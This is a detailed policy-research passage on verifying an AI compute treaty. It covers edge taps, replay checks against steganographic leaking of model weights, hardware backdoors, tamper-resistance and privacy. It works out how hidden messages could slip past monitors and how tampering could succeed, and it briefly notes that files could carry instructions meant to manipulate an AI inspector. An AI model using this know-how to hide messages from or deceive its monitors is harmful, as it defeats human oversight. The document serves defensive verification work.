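The 0.1-bit figure is meant as an upper limit, since it assumes the attacker makes perfect use of every close call, but it applies only to ordinary prompts. A Prover can pose as a customer and send prompts that produce more close calls, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much this would help the Prover. Their check also doesn't cover a model that reveals secrets as part of its intended behavior, because an honest replay would reproduce the message.

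False alarms are another difficulty. The paper gives their rate as below 1% in its summary and 0.01% in its list of results. The lower figure rests on at most about 25 falsely flagged tokens, because the test covered 500 answers of no more than 500 tokens each. Even at 0.01%, checking everything that 200,000 chips write would raise 40,000 false alarms a second. The Verifier would have to look for patterns over many answers. Rinberg and colleagues don't prescribe how, because the right method depends on how the attacker spreads the message. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses this threat with a type of statistical test that remains valid however often someone checks the accumulating evidence.

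### Replay on different hardware

Karvonen and colleagues used the same idea to check whether a provider runs the model it claims to run. They tested three models on about a million tokens per setup, including honest setups with different chips. With a shared seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. The method needed at most 300 tokens to reliably detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's cached attention data less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

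One of their tests resembles a hidden message more closely. They made the software ignore the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and pick at random between the top two candidates. A Prover who made that choice deliberately could send up to 0.01 bits per token, or 4 megabits a second from 200,000 chips. When the honest setups included two generations of Nvidia chips, the standard score failed to detect the random picks for the 30-billion-parameter model. It did detect them when provider and checker used the same hardware, and other ways of combining the scores also helped. For a treaty, this is a strong reason to equip the verification cluster with the same chips as the data center.

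In tests, compact fingerprints of a model's intermediate results also revealed 4-bit compression after only two tokens. But fingerprints can't replace the seed check here, because they show that the declared model processed a text, and the model would also produce valid fingerprints for a text that someone else had written.

### Why one estimate is 100 bits and another 40 million

In a research note from the same month as the gateway paper, Cankaya guessed that only about 100 bits a second would remain after mitigation. The note assumes 100,000 chips that each write 1,000 tokens a second, and the paper assumes twice as many chips at twice the speed, which explains a factor of four in the difference between the two estimates. The remaining factor of 100,000 depends on how exact replay is.

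At the note's rate of 100 million tokens a second, 100 bits a second leaves one hidden bit per million tokens. This is possible only if replay reproduces the answers almost perfectly. The note treats answers as derivable by the Verifier from the recorded inputs, so mostly diagnostics and similar fields remain free to carry hidden messages. It describes its figures as informed guesses at best. The paper instead uses the inexact replay that researchers had measured by 2025.

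| Hidden bits per token | Basis | Rate from 200,000 chips | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | No check, any token allowed | 7 gigabits a second | 19 minutes |
| 0.1 | Rinberg and colleagues' measurement, rounded up | 40 megabits a second | 2.3 days |
| 0.02 | Their estimate if the receiver doesn't know the seed | 8 megabits a second | 12 days |
| 0.000001 | Implied by the research note's guess | 400 bits a second | 630 years |

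The third row probably doesn't apply to a treaty, because it requires that the recipient can't learn the seeds. A Prover would be both sender and recipient, and has to keep the seeds for later challenges.

By the paper's estimate, edge taps alone would fall short of Cankaya's own standard. At 0.1 bits per token, every 160 to 320 tokens of visible text can carry one hidden token, so a Prover could smuggle out hidden tokens equal to 0.3% to 0.6% of the cluster's output, compared with the 0.1% in his threat model. The figure of 40 megabits a second assumes that all chips are writing text at full speed and that the Prover manipulates every answer, but a hundredth of that rate would still carry out a one-terabyte model in under eight months.

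### How close exact replay is

Engineers have made much progress on this since 2025, mostly because reproducible results make software easier to debug and training more stable. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab published versions of the main calculations that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a small Qwen model then gave identical answers in 1,000 runs. The widely used programs vLLM and SGLang now offer similar modes.

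The fixed order can be slow, because the fastest way to add up the numbers depends on the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one request that needed a reproducible answer forced its whole batch onto the slower calculations, cutting speed by 56%. The paper's alternative runs the fast version first, checks its output with a reproducible one and rolls back if the two differ. This saves the most time when few requests need reproducible answers. Under a treaty all of them would, because the Prover must not know which answers the Verifier will challenge.

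Other developers report much lower overhead. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the overhead of its reproducible calculations as minimal in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), though this is its own assessment. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast calculations but always gives them batches of the same shape. Most of these calculations give a token the same result wherever it sits in such a batch. To check one answer, a Verifier might then need to know only the shape of the batch, without loading the other users' requests.

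The existing reproducible modes are not yet exact enough, however. *Vosti* (2026) tested those of vLLM and SGLang while varying the batch size, the way the software divides up long prompts, and its reuse of earlier results. Both modes produced mismatches in the scores from which the model's probabilities are calculated. A mismatch often leaves the chosen word unchanged, but as long as mismatches occur, the Verifier has to tolerate some deviation. The paper presents its own system, also called Vosti, which is designed to avoid these mismatches.

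The output of image models also changes with the batch, but *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) identifies no comparable remedy that anyone has evaluated for them. This could matter a great deal, since in Cankaya's experiments a fast image model produced about 300 times more output data per chip-hour than language models do.

Exact replay also needs the right hardware, because a different chip may add numbers in a different order. Cankaya and colleagues would require the Prover to log the seeds, the software versions, the make-up of each batch and how the work was divided among chips. The Verifier could repeat the calculation on identical chips or imitate those chips in software. Researchers have published accurate models of the arithmetic units in Nvidia's chips, but imitating a whole system would be much more work.

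If replay can't be made exact, the warden could take over the sampling. For each token, the chips would send the warden the scores of about 50 candidates. The warden would add a little noise to the scores, enough to mask the rounding differences, and return its choice. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to add only microseconds per token. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a simpler rule that requires the server to take the alphabetically first token whenever several are plausible. Neither group has reported testing its proposal.

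### Messages sent inward

The gateway device cleans the headers and timing of incoming traffic too, but not its content. Cankaya and colleagues mention that a warden could rephrase prompts and re-encode images without changing their meaning. This might make the answers worse, and they leave the idea to future research.

Until then, a cheater can send in large amounts of data and code and needs the scarce outgoing capacity only for the answer. According to the paper, whether incoming content also needs a warden depends on whether a cheater could do valuable work that has a very small output.

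## Resisting tampering when neither side trusts the other's chips

All the checks so far assume that the tap works as specified. But the Verifier supplies the tap and the Prover houses it, so both have a chance to tamper with it, and both have a motive. If the Prover gained control of a tap, it could leave forbidden traffic out of the record and sign the rest. The Verifier could build a tap that leaks users' requests by hiding them among the hashes it sends back to the Verifier. If the tap is active, the Verifier could also alter traffic to sabotage the Prover's work.

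Cankaya assumes that each state works with all its companies and has some of the most capable hackers in the world. He concludes that neither state should trust any chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it.

### Why a chip that both sides trust is hard to make

Chip designers buy finished blocks of circuitry from other companies, and any of these blocks may contain a backdoor. A factory can alter the circuit during production, and someone can swap the silicon before the package is sealed. Cankaya and colleagues point out that nobody can repair such changes once the chip is in use. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines countermeasures from design through manufacture and finds that no single one gives enough protection.

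Researchers have built a working backdoor by changing only a chip's dopants, the small impurities that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Such a change adds no components and moves no wires, and according to Cankaya, it is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

Making everything at home would also be difficult. Trippel, Shin and colleagues noted in *ICAS* (2020) that leading factories cost so much that even nation states must have their fastest chips made elsewhere. A tap can use older chips, but it also needs a fast signal processor to turn light into bits. Cankaya expects securing the supply of such processors would take years and expensive facilities, even if only one state had to trust them.

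It is unclear how often anyone does this. The European computing network HiPEAC says real cases of malicious circuits have not been conclusively documented. The blockchain research company Flashbots, in *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, infers from known betrayals by suppliers that undetected malicious hardware is probably in use. Both could be right, since a successful backdoor would leave little to document. A state that can't rule out a backdoor would still have to plan for one.

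Ilhan and colleagues want to make trust in chips measurable. They propose checking the most critical chips most thoroughly, having neutral authorities carry out the checks, and giving manufacturers ways to share data without exposing their secrets. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by letting each side watch what the other's chips send out.

### How each side watches the other's device

The procedure for a single hash is as follows:

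1. The Verifier's processor hashes the traffic and sends the result out over a dedicated fiber.
2. A passive splitter on this fiber gives the Prover a copy of every bit. The Prover computes the hash from its own record of the traffic and compares the two.
3. The original signal enters a re-timer, a device that the Prover controls. It sends the bits on with new light, on a schedule that the Verifier's processor cannot influence.
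4. A second splitter, behind the re-timer, returns a copy to the Verifier's device, which checks that the hash has not changed.

If the Verifier's processor replaced a hash with a stolen secret, the Prover would notice in the second step. Recomputation would not reveal a message hidden in the color or timing of the light, because the bits would still be correct. The re-timer removes such messages. Without the re-timer, the splitter might also hide part of the signal from the Prover, because the share of light that a fused splitter diverts depends on the light's color.

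A malicious processor could also signal through the order in which it sends hashes. Cankaya would therefore fix that order to match the traffic and deliver the hashes in batches at fixed intervals.

Detecting a false hash may come too late to protect the Prover. The hash could carry 256 bits, enough to leak an encryption key, and the Verifier would have the key even if the Prover noticed a second later. The re-timer could prevent this by holding each batch until the Prover has recomputed it. The Prover could then delay evidence, but the Verifier would notice an overdue batch.

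Unlike a passive tap, an active tap handles the live traffic and could alter it, so sabotage requires a separate check. Cankaya proposes placing passive taps before and after the active one so that the Prover can compare what went in with what came out. The payloads must be identical, but the headers will differ because the active tap rewrites them. The comparison reveals an altered payload but doesn't stop it from arriving.

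| Component | Who controls it | Purpose | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | Verifier | Creates a record that the Prover cannot falsify | Copies its output and recomputes the hashes |
| Re-timer | Prover | Removes messages hidden in light or timing | Compares the hashes before and after it |
| Machines that generate random header values | One for each side | Keep either side from choosing the values | Compares the headers with the agreed numbers |
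| Splitters, isolators and cables | Neither side alone | Determine who receives which signal | Joint inspection |

### What both sides still have to trust

Both sides need to trust the components in the last row of the table, but these contain no logic. An inspector can examine a fused splitter under a microscope. An optical isolator lets light through in only one direction, so neither side can use its copy of the signal to interfere with the original. If the only reliable inspection destroys a part, Cankaya wants technicians to be able to replace that part during operation, so that either side can send it to a laboratory without notice.

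Links that carry the Verifier's challenges into the verification cluster need extra protection, because a signal sent back along them could leak the Prover's secrets. Cankaya would build these links with a sender that has no light sensor and a receiver that has no laser. The Prover would also monitor the fiber on both sides of the isolator for light traveling the wrong way.

Cables may be a greater risk than splitters. If the Prover connects a tap to a harmless copy of the traffic and sends the real traffic elsewhere, the tap produces valid hashes of the wrong data. No signature or recomputation can reveal this. The Verifier therefore depends on the cameras and guards that watch the cabling, even if every chip works correctly.

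Signatures are another gap, because the Prover can't recompute them without the tap's signing key. Many common schemes put a fresh random number into each signature, so the same message has many valid signatures. A malicious tap could choose that number to carry a secret, and a Verifier with a copy of the key could read it. At 256 hidden bits per signature and one signature a second, leaking a terabyte would take about 1,000 years. But if the tap signed a hash for every 150 frames at the 100,000-chip site described earlier, it could leak about 340 megabits a second. The tap should therefore sign many hashes at once and use a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message.

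Even a perfectly checked device can send information by failing. Cankaya cites work by Yen and Joye on devices that deliberately give a wrong result, so that the comparison fails and no output appears. He counts this as one bit per fault and wants the parties to agree on a maximum number of faults. The timing of the fault could reveal more. If the Verifier can tell in which second of a month a fault occurred, it can learn roughly 21 bits, and one fault a month would carry a 256-bit key in a year. If the re-timer released hashes only once an hour, each fault would carry fewer than 10 bits.

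The reverse problem is how the Verifier's device can report tampering. Its only connection to the outside runs through the Prover's re-timer, so the Prover could block a warning. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel as an open problem. The device could stop signing hashes, which the Verifier would notice at the next scheduled delivery. But a power cut would look the same, and Cankaya has not settled how to power the taps securely.

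### Several processors from different suppliers

Watching the tap's output protects the Prover much better than the Verifier, because a dishonest Prover won't report missing hashes. The Verifier therefore needs another reason to trust its own device.

Cankaya proposes building each tap from several very simple processors with separate supply chains. They all hash the same traffic and compare results. For the verification cluster, he recommends at least three small groups of machines, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Splitters send each group the same inputs, and no result leaves the cluster until all the groups' results match.

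Suppose the Prover has a 5% chance of compromising each of three supply chains. If those chances are independent, its chance of compromising all three is 1 in 8,000. But if all three processors contain the same part, and the Prover has a 1% chance of compromising that part, its overall chance rises to at least 1 in 100. This is why Cankaya wants the devices to share as little hardware and software as possible. Redundancy also makes the system less reliable, because a fault in any one of the devices can stop the results.

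Aircraft and railways already use redundant computers that compare their results, but mainly to catch accidental faults. An accident is unlikely to affect three different computers in the same way, but an attacker would try to make that happen. A research system called SAFER PATH was designed for processors that may contain malicious circuits, and its design calls for processors of different kinds. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on one FPGA, so it tested how results are compared but not whether using different processors helps.

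Hashing suits this approach because every correct processor gives exactly the same answer. Replaying a large AI model is much harder because no small, simple processor is fast enough. Cankaya would have a simple trusted device control an untrusted AI chip that does the calculation. The trusted device gives the chip the recorded inputs but withholds the Prover's claimed output. A malicious chip can't copy an output it doesn't have, so it has to do the calculation. The trusted device then compares the chip's output with the claimed one.

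The Prover supplies the inputs for this test, including technical details such as the batch size. A malicious chip could fake a match if these inputs contained a hint about the claimed output. The treaty would therefore need strict formats for the inputs too.

The trusted device could be small. In a related system called TrustGuard, a checker holds back an untrusted processor's output until it has verified how the processor produced it. The prototype checker took 3,543 lines of hardware code. Cankaya considers this small enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the circuit follows its specification for every possible input.

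### Protecting the tap's chips and keys

Formal verification has already worked for cryptographic circuits, and Cankaya notes that reading packet headers takes far simpler logic than general networking. But a proof covers only the design, and the factory may have built something different. Baker and colleagues therefore separate two tasks: showing that the design has no backdoor, and showing that the finished hardware matches it.

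FPGAs help with the second task because their owner configures the circuit after manufacture, so an attacker at the factory can't know which part of the chip will later do the hashing. The German company Infodas sells an FPGA-based network card whose circuit is loaded in a secure facility. Authorities have approved it for German, EU and NATO information classified up to SECRET. This shows that allied governments can trust such a card, but a rival might not accept it.

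An FPGA still has fixed parts, such as the circuits that load its configuration, and a factory could tamper with those. After installation, anyone who reaches the configuration port could load a circuit that skips certain traffic, so the port has to be sealed or removed. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet built an active warden as a fixed circuit in an FPGA.

A tap's keys have to stay secret through transport, installation and years of use in a building the Prover controls. A Prover who extracts a tap's key can sign false hashes from then on, but can't replace earlier hashes because the Verifier already holds them. If a tap contains several processors with separate keys, the Prover has to extract every key to sign false hashes.

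Baker and colleagues also warn that a hardware designer under pressure from its government could sign a firmware update that exposes the keys. Designers normally keep the authority to sign updates to firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. The parties would need a way to revoke this authority, or a tap that cannot accept updates. The second option is simpler, but nobody could fix an error without replacing the device.

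### Custody, seals and teardown

Either side could replace genuine taps with altered ones during transport. Cankaya proposes keeping the taps, their containers and the vehicles under surveillance from the factory to the data center. This would prevent a swap in transit but would not protect against a backdoor already in the tap when it left the factory.

After installation, seals can show that someone has opened the device, and cameras can show who. Engineers can also use tiny manufacturing differences in a chip as a fingerprint that is hard to copy. None of this detects an attack over the network. Cankaya doubts that any seal will withstand an unknown, highly capable attacker in the near future, if ever, so he also relies on people to guard the equipment. Guards can be bribed or threatened, so he suggests teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

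Random teardown could catch alterations that all these measures missed. In his research note, Cankaya estimates that about 150 FPGAs could handle the edge of a 200,000-chip site, even with far more traffic than he expects. The Prover might need to alter only one of them, just as it might need only one untapped fiber. If inspectors destroyed ten of the 150 at random, they would have a 1 in 15 chance of choosing the altered one.

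At the assumed price of $5,000 per FPGA, the Verifier could afford to destroy many more. If it ordered 300 and destroyed half of them for inspection before installation, it would have an even chance of including a single altered chip in the inspected half. The destroyed chips would cost $750,000, less than a fifth of the price of one AI rack. Laboratories can also record a chip's electrical behavior before taking it apart, then compare other chips with that record without destroying them. Both methods depend on the laboratory recognizing the alteration, and the dopant experiment shows that it might not.

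### Building the checks into AI chips

Trusted execution environments, the protected areas described earlier, already let a chip prove to a remote party what it is running, a process called attestation. The chip contains a secret key, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. When a program starts, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash with the secret key. The other party checks the signature and the certificate.

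That is useful for a customer who trusts the manufacturer but not the cloud company. It is much less useful between rival states, because a government could make its own manufacturer certify a false key. The manufacturer's competence also matters, since a flaw that exposes the key lets someone else imitate the chip.

Advocates of on-chip verification think international oversight of production could solve this. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a special processor that would enforce agreed rules on AI chips. The factory's machines could be locked to one approved design, and a representative of an international body would have to authorize any change. Cameras would monitor production, and independent researchers would receive randomly selected chips to attack.

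An attacker would then have to alter several machines without the overseers noticing and put backdoors into particular batches. They would also have to manipulate the random selection so that those batches went to a corrupt testing facility, and hope that the final checks missed the backdoors. These steps are a serious obstacle for a government that wants to avoid discovery. Like the tap designs, this approach relies on many people who distrust one another checking the same thing. But the overseers would have to protect a chip factory, which is far more complex than a set of splitters.

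The potential benefits are also greater. A mechanism inside the chip could monitor work that never crosses a tap, such as a training run within one large rack or pod. It could also stop forbidden work instead of only recording it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that each contain thousands of separate security blocks, which check for a valid license before the chip may operate. Physically disabling a few of these blocks would achieve little because so many others would remain.

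Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, also expect commercial advantages. Data centers could prove that nobody had altered their customers' work, and companies could export chips widely while limiting their use and protecting trade secrets. If customers wanted these features anyway, a treaty could build on hardware already in use. They call for a publicly funded research program to develop the hardware.

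The main difficulty for a treaty in the near future is that the off-switch proposal is for the next generation of chips, and existing chips can't be retrofitted with new silicon. The Hardware AI Governance Lab at Oxford, with which Cankaya is affiliated, expects to publish its first design profile in late 2026 and to support prototypes later. According to Baker and colleagues, on-chip verification also needs certain firmware to be present all the time, while other methods need it only during occasional checks.

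Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to AI chips that two rival states could both trust. This seems right for an agreement that has to start within months, but less convincing for one meant to last decades, because fast internal networks are hiding more and more work from outside taps. The tap designs also don't fully remove the problem of untrusted chips. A dishonest designer could understate how fast its AI chips are, leaving room for work that the Verifier's accounting doesn't include. Baker and colleagues suggest determining the chips' real speed by comparing new chips with known ones or taking some apart layer by layer.

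### Precedents from nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same two-sided problem. They want to confirm that an object is a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the host worries that a detailed measurement could reveal the design. The inspectors, in turn, worry that the host has rigged the detector to give the expected answer.

Engineers responded with information barriers, which analyze the measurement in isolation and release only a simple result. Cankaya cites two American examples. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows inspectors only whether the object passed. TRIS uses custom hardware built only to analyze a compressed radiation spectrum. The verification cluster follows the same principle.

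Information barriers are a weaker precedent for the tap's electronics. They depend on devices that both sides accept, and Cankaya concludes that three decades of research produced none more complex than extremely minimal chips. A review he quotes found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. An information barrier also handles one object at a time, while an edge tap may have to process 200 million frames a second for years.

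A tap's output is easier to check than a radiation detector's, because hashing the same traffic always gives the same result. The Prover can therefore check every hash with its own equipment. Radioactive decay is random, so two detectors never record exactly the same measurement, and the host can't check the inspectors' device bit by bit. In the verification cluster, results can be checked exactly only if the two sides' machines can replay a model's answers exactly.

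## Keeping confidential data and uncovered work private

An edge tap reads whatever enters or leaves the data center, including much that has nothing to do with the agreement. Baker and colleagues want verification to protect companies' trade secrets, state secrets and the privacy of people whose details appear in AI datasets. In a data center, that means protecting model weights, training data, the code for training and running models, and customers' prompts and the answers to them. The same site may host work that the agreement doesn't cover, such as a weather simulation, a university's small experiment or a government's intelligence analysis.

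A rival would probably most like to steal the model weights. These rarely cross the edge taps, but the verification cluster needs them to replay an answer. According to Cankaya, the cluster also needs any custom code that runs on the chips. A challenge to one ordinary conversation can therefore bring a company's most valuable secrets into a room that also contains the Verifier's machines.

### Work that the agreement does not cover

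A tap reads only headers, so it cannot distinguish covered traffic from uncovered traffic. Its hashes don't show whether the data behind them are a file, a prompt or a login session. Someone has to examine the data to find out, so a treaty needs a rule for work that the Prover doesn't want examined.

The simplest rule is to treat all traffic alike. If the Verifier challenges a weather simulation, the cluster confirms that it is one and reports only that the hash passed. Many companies might accept this, but an intelligence agency probably would not, because its data would pass through machines that a rival controls. Harack and colleagues nevertheless assume that treaties may have to cover even secret military and intelligence uses of AI. They call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the openness needed to prove compliance would make it less secure.

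Letting the Prover mark some traffic as exempt from challenges would create a large loophole. If 5% of the output of a 100,000-chip site were exempt, the Prover could send out 16 gigabits a second at full speed, enough to move a one-terabyte model in about eight minutes. If 5% of the chips were exempt too, those 5,000 chips could repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run in about 220 days. Limiting hidden messages in the other 95% of the traffic would then achieve very little.

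Exempt work is safer on its own chips, cables and storage, with no connection to the monitored machines. The taps then never handle its data, and the Verifier only has to count and limit the exempt chips. A thousand chips, which is below the scale that Baker and colleagues try to cover, would need about three years for the same training run. But at 2,000 tokens a second each, they could generate about 170 billion tokens a day, so a limit that tightly restricts training may still allow heavy use of a finished model.

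A treaty can also exclude whole sites. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would spare a military base from inspections. The Verifier would have to judge from satellite images and intelligence whether an excluded site contained a large cluster. These methods can show broadly how a state is investing in chips and power, but not what the chips compute.

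Baker and colleagues suggest several approaches for work that isn't AI. The Prover could run it on ordinary processors or, if possible, do the same task with a neural network that the Verifier can check like any other. The parties could develop a separate test for a common type of program, or classify a program as non-AI from its code or how it moves data. If the work isn't sensitive, the Prover could show it to the Verifier. Moving the work to ordinary processors seems the cleanest solution, though some scientific programs would run much more slowly there.

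Small AI projects are harder to leave out. Baker and colleagues point out that checking only large-scale computing would limit government overreach, but an edge tap hashes all traffic, including a student's question. Cankaya wants evidence detailed enough to identify each run of a model, so that the cluster can check almost any rule, and he asks readers whether this is too ambitious. The cluster's software can also change, so the parties could later search stored conversations for things that no rule mentioned when users wrote them. This makes cheating riskier, because a cheater can't know what future software will detect, but it also makes customers' privacy depend on who has the right to approve new checks.

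### What the Verifier receives and can infer

The Verifier never receives the traffic itself, but each stage of Cankaya's procedure reveals something.

| Stage | What the Verifier receives | What it could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Hashes, in batches | How much traffic there was, and when |
| Labeling (optional) | Descriptions such as "answer to a prompt" or "file download" | The mix of work and how it changes |
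| Successful check | Which hashes passed | That the data matched the record and the agreed rules |
| Failed check | Which hashes belong to suspicious data | When the suspected violation took place |

Traffic volume may be the most revealing of these. If each hash covers 150 frames, the 100,000-chip site from earlier sections produces about 1.3 million hashes a second at full load and half as many at half load. The Verifier could count the hashes to track demand for the Prover's AI services hour by hour, notice every outage, and see how quickly a new product attracted users.

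A hash tree could hide most of this. The tap would send one root hash every second, whether the network was busy or idle. The Verifier would challenge positions in the tree without knowing which were empty. The cluster would have to report an empty position the same way as a passed check, or the Verifier could estimate the traffic from the share of empty ones. Any comparison of the traffic with the chips' capacity would also have to take place inside the cluster.

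The choice of challenges can expose the Verifier's secrets too. If the Verifier suddenly challenges hundreds of hashes from one night in March, the Prover may conclude that an informant has reported something about that night. The Verifier could hide ten targeted challenges among 3,000 random ones, but only if it chooses all of them itself. The Prover then couldn't be sure that the Verifier wasn't deliberately selecting its most sensitive work. Choosing challenges with jointly generated random numbers would prevent this, but it would also prevent the Verifier from following a tip.

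### Guessing what is behind a hash

Although nobody can reverse a hash, anyone can guess the data, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. This works whenever there are few plausible guesses. If each hash covers one token in a known format, the Verifier can hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, then look up the hashes of every answer to recover its tokens.

Longer messages are harder to guess because the possibilities multiply. If each token could be any of V candidates, a message of n tokens has Vⁿ possible versions. Cankaya and colleagues assume an attacker whose chip computes 200 trillion hashes a second, a rate taken from Bitcoin mining:

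- 200 trillion hashes × 2.6 million seconds = about 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses a month
- longest message it can guess = log(5.2 × 10²⁰) / log(V)

With 200,000 candidates per token, this gives 3.9 tokens. A thousand such chips would add only about half a token. But real text is much more predictable than random tokens, so the paper repeats the calculation with 1,000 likely candidates at each position and gets about 7 tokens. It therefore recommends putting at least 10 tokens in each message. Alternatively, each hash could cover about 100 frames, even if every frame carries only one token.

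The two remedies differ more than the paper suggests. A good language model can often narrow the next token to far fewer than 1,000 candidates, especially in code or standard phrases. The table extends the calculation to text this predictable.

| Candidates per token | Tokens that one chip can guess in a month |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 20.7 |
| 2 | 69 |

If each token has ten candidates, a 10-token message has only 10 billion possible versions, and the chip could hash them all in 50 microseconds. Producing that many plausible guesses would take much longer than hashing them, so the lower rows exaggerate the danger. Still, 10 tokens leave little margin. If a hash covered 100 tokens, the chip would need about 200 million years to try every version, even with just two candidates per token. Grouping frames also protects short prompts and administrators' commands, which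 a rule about answer length would not.

Cankaya and colleagues consider their scenario pessimistic. A chip built for these longer messages would probably be 10 to 100 times slower than a Bitcoin chip, and the Verifier would need to know which hashes were worth attacking. Messages today also contain details, such as the time of the answer, that an attacker must know to reproduce the hash.

But other parts of the scheme may remove that last protection. The treaty would standardize formats and eliminate unpredictable details to save storage and leave less room for hidden messages. This would make a Prover's messages easier to guess, because the Prover could choose fewer details freely. Labels would also show the Verifier which hashes were computed from answers and which from files.

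Grouping does not stop a Verifier that suspects the Prover of using a particular dataset from hashing its own copy and looking for matches. The Verifier would need to divide the data exactly as the tap does, which is difficult when thousands of users' messages are mixed together but much easier for one large file sent over an otherwise quiet link. Identical data also produce identical hashes, so the Verifier could notice repeated transfers of one file even if it had never seen the file.

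Adding a secret random number to each hash, as in the postal game of rock-paper-scissors, would solve all of this. The Prover would give the tap a fresh 256-bit number for each hash and store it with the traffic for later challenges. The Verifier would then have to guess the number as well as the message, which is infeasible even if the message is a single token. The tap is supposed to stay simple and would need an extra input, and the Prover would have to store a little more data. That seems worthwhile for hashes that a rival state may keep for decades.

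### Limiting what the verification cluster says

The cluster may handle model weights and thousands of private conversations but output only a list of hashes that passed. Cankaya suggests that if the cluster finds a violation, it could report the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data.

Baker and colleagues add that the Prover can often work out the answer in advance, because it has the data and knows the tests, and then check the output for anything extra. This doesn't work if the Verifier keeps its test questions secret, as it might when testing whether a model is dangerous. A Prover that knew the questions could prepare the model to pass. For secret tests, the agreed software could run the Verifier's questions on the model, block access to individual weights, and release only "pass" or "fail".

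The Verifier could extract confidential data even through yes-or-no answers. If it could choose a new question for each of 3,000 daily challenges, it could learn up to 3,000 bits a day, or about 137 kilobytes a year. That is far too little for a model's weights, but more than enough for encryption keys or the names of customers. Comparing results between machines doesn't prevent this, since all the machines would return the same correct answer to an intrusive question. To prevent it, both parties have to agree on the questions. Cankaya suggests that a simple trusted device could check that both parties have signed a program before the cluster runs it.

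Judging whether a conversation breaks a rule requires more than comparing numbers, so he expects AI inspectors to read the challenged data. One protocol he cites, *Agentic Witnessing*, lets a language model read private files but return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits each answer to two bits. The files could, however, contain instructions meant to manipulate the inspector, a risk the protocol's designers acknowledge. Anthropic's Clio system shows that AI can summarize how customers use a service while employees see only general patterns. But Anthropic runs Clio on its own customers' data, with no rival state's equipment present.

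A short answer also makes violations hard to prove to others. The Verifier could announce that a certain hash failed, and the Prover could reply that the inspector had misunderstood a harmless conversation. Someone would have to look at the conversation to settle the dispute, so the treaty would have to say in advance who could look and how much they could see.

If every data center has its own cluster, each cluster is another place where secrets could leak to the Verifier. A few shared clusters would be easier to protect, but the Prover would have to send its data out of the data center.

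### Zero-knowledge proofs as a replacement

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a color-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. His friend says they differ but doesn't want to say which is red. The man puts the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. His friend then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the man can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

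Cryptographers can produce such proofs for computations. A Prover could use one to show that the declared model produced the recorded answer from the recorded prompt, without having to load the weights, prompt or answer onto the Verifier's machines. Cankaya thinks these proofs could later replace the verification cluster. The taps would still have to read the traffic to hash it, so the Prover would still need the safeguards around the taps.

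The main obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. ZKML, a system Cankaya cites, took about an hour on 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory to prove one run of a model with 81 million parameters. zkLLM is much faster. It took 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, to prove that a 13-billion-parameter Llama model had processed 2,048 tokens, a rate of about 108 proofs per chip per day.

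With random sampling, the Verifier needs proofs for only a small share of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the Verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, he expects each proof to need ten times as much computation, so the same assurance would take 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of a 200,000-chip site. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the models tested so far.

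It also covers only the replay. A complete proof would have to show that the prompt and answer match the tap's hashes and that the content complies with the treaty. If an AI inspector judged the content, the Prover would also have to prove that the inspector was run correctly.

These proofs work with whole numbers, and no one has yet found a way to reproduce an AI chip's rounding exactly inside them. The proof therefore has to tolerate small deviations, which again leaves room for hidden messages. Standard methods also reveal the model's structure, such as its number of layers, which some companies keep secret. A newer technique reveals only the model's approximate size, but it was designed for convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images.

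### Keeping customers' data for later challenges

A hash is useless to the Verifier if the Prover has deleted the data it was computed from, but keeping that data may conflict with the law and with companies' promises to their customers. Baker and colleagues note that prompts can include medical records or classified intelligence, and that OpenAI and Anthropic offer some customers "zero data retention", under which the company does not keep their data. A treaty that required companies to store every prompt for a year would end that option.

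European law shows how difficult this could be. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organizations keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. People can demand that a company delete their data unless EU or national law requires the company to keep it. A treaty between the United States and China would not by itself create such a requirement in Europe. The EU or its member states would have to pass a law that is proportionate to its purpose.

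Blanket retention might fail that test. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law requiring telecommunications companies to keep records of their customers' communications for six months to two years. Those records showed who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. A duty to keep the full text of everyone's conversations with AI would intrude much further, although a court might give more weight to preventing a catastrophe than to ordinary police work.

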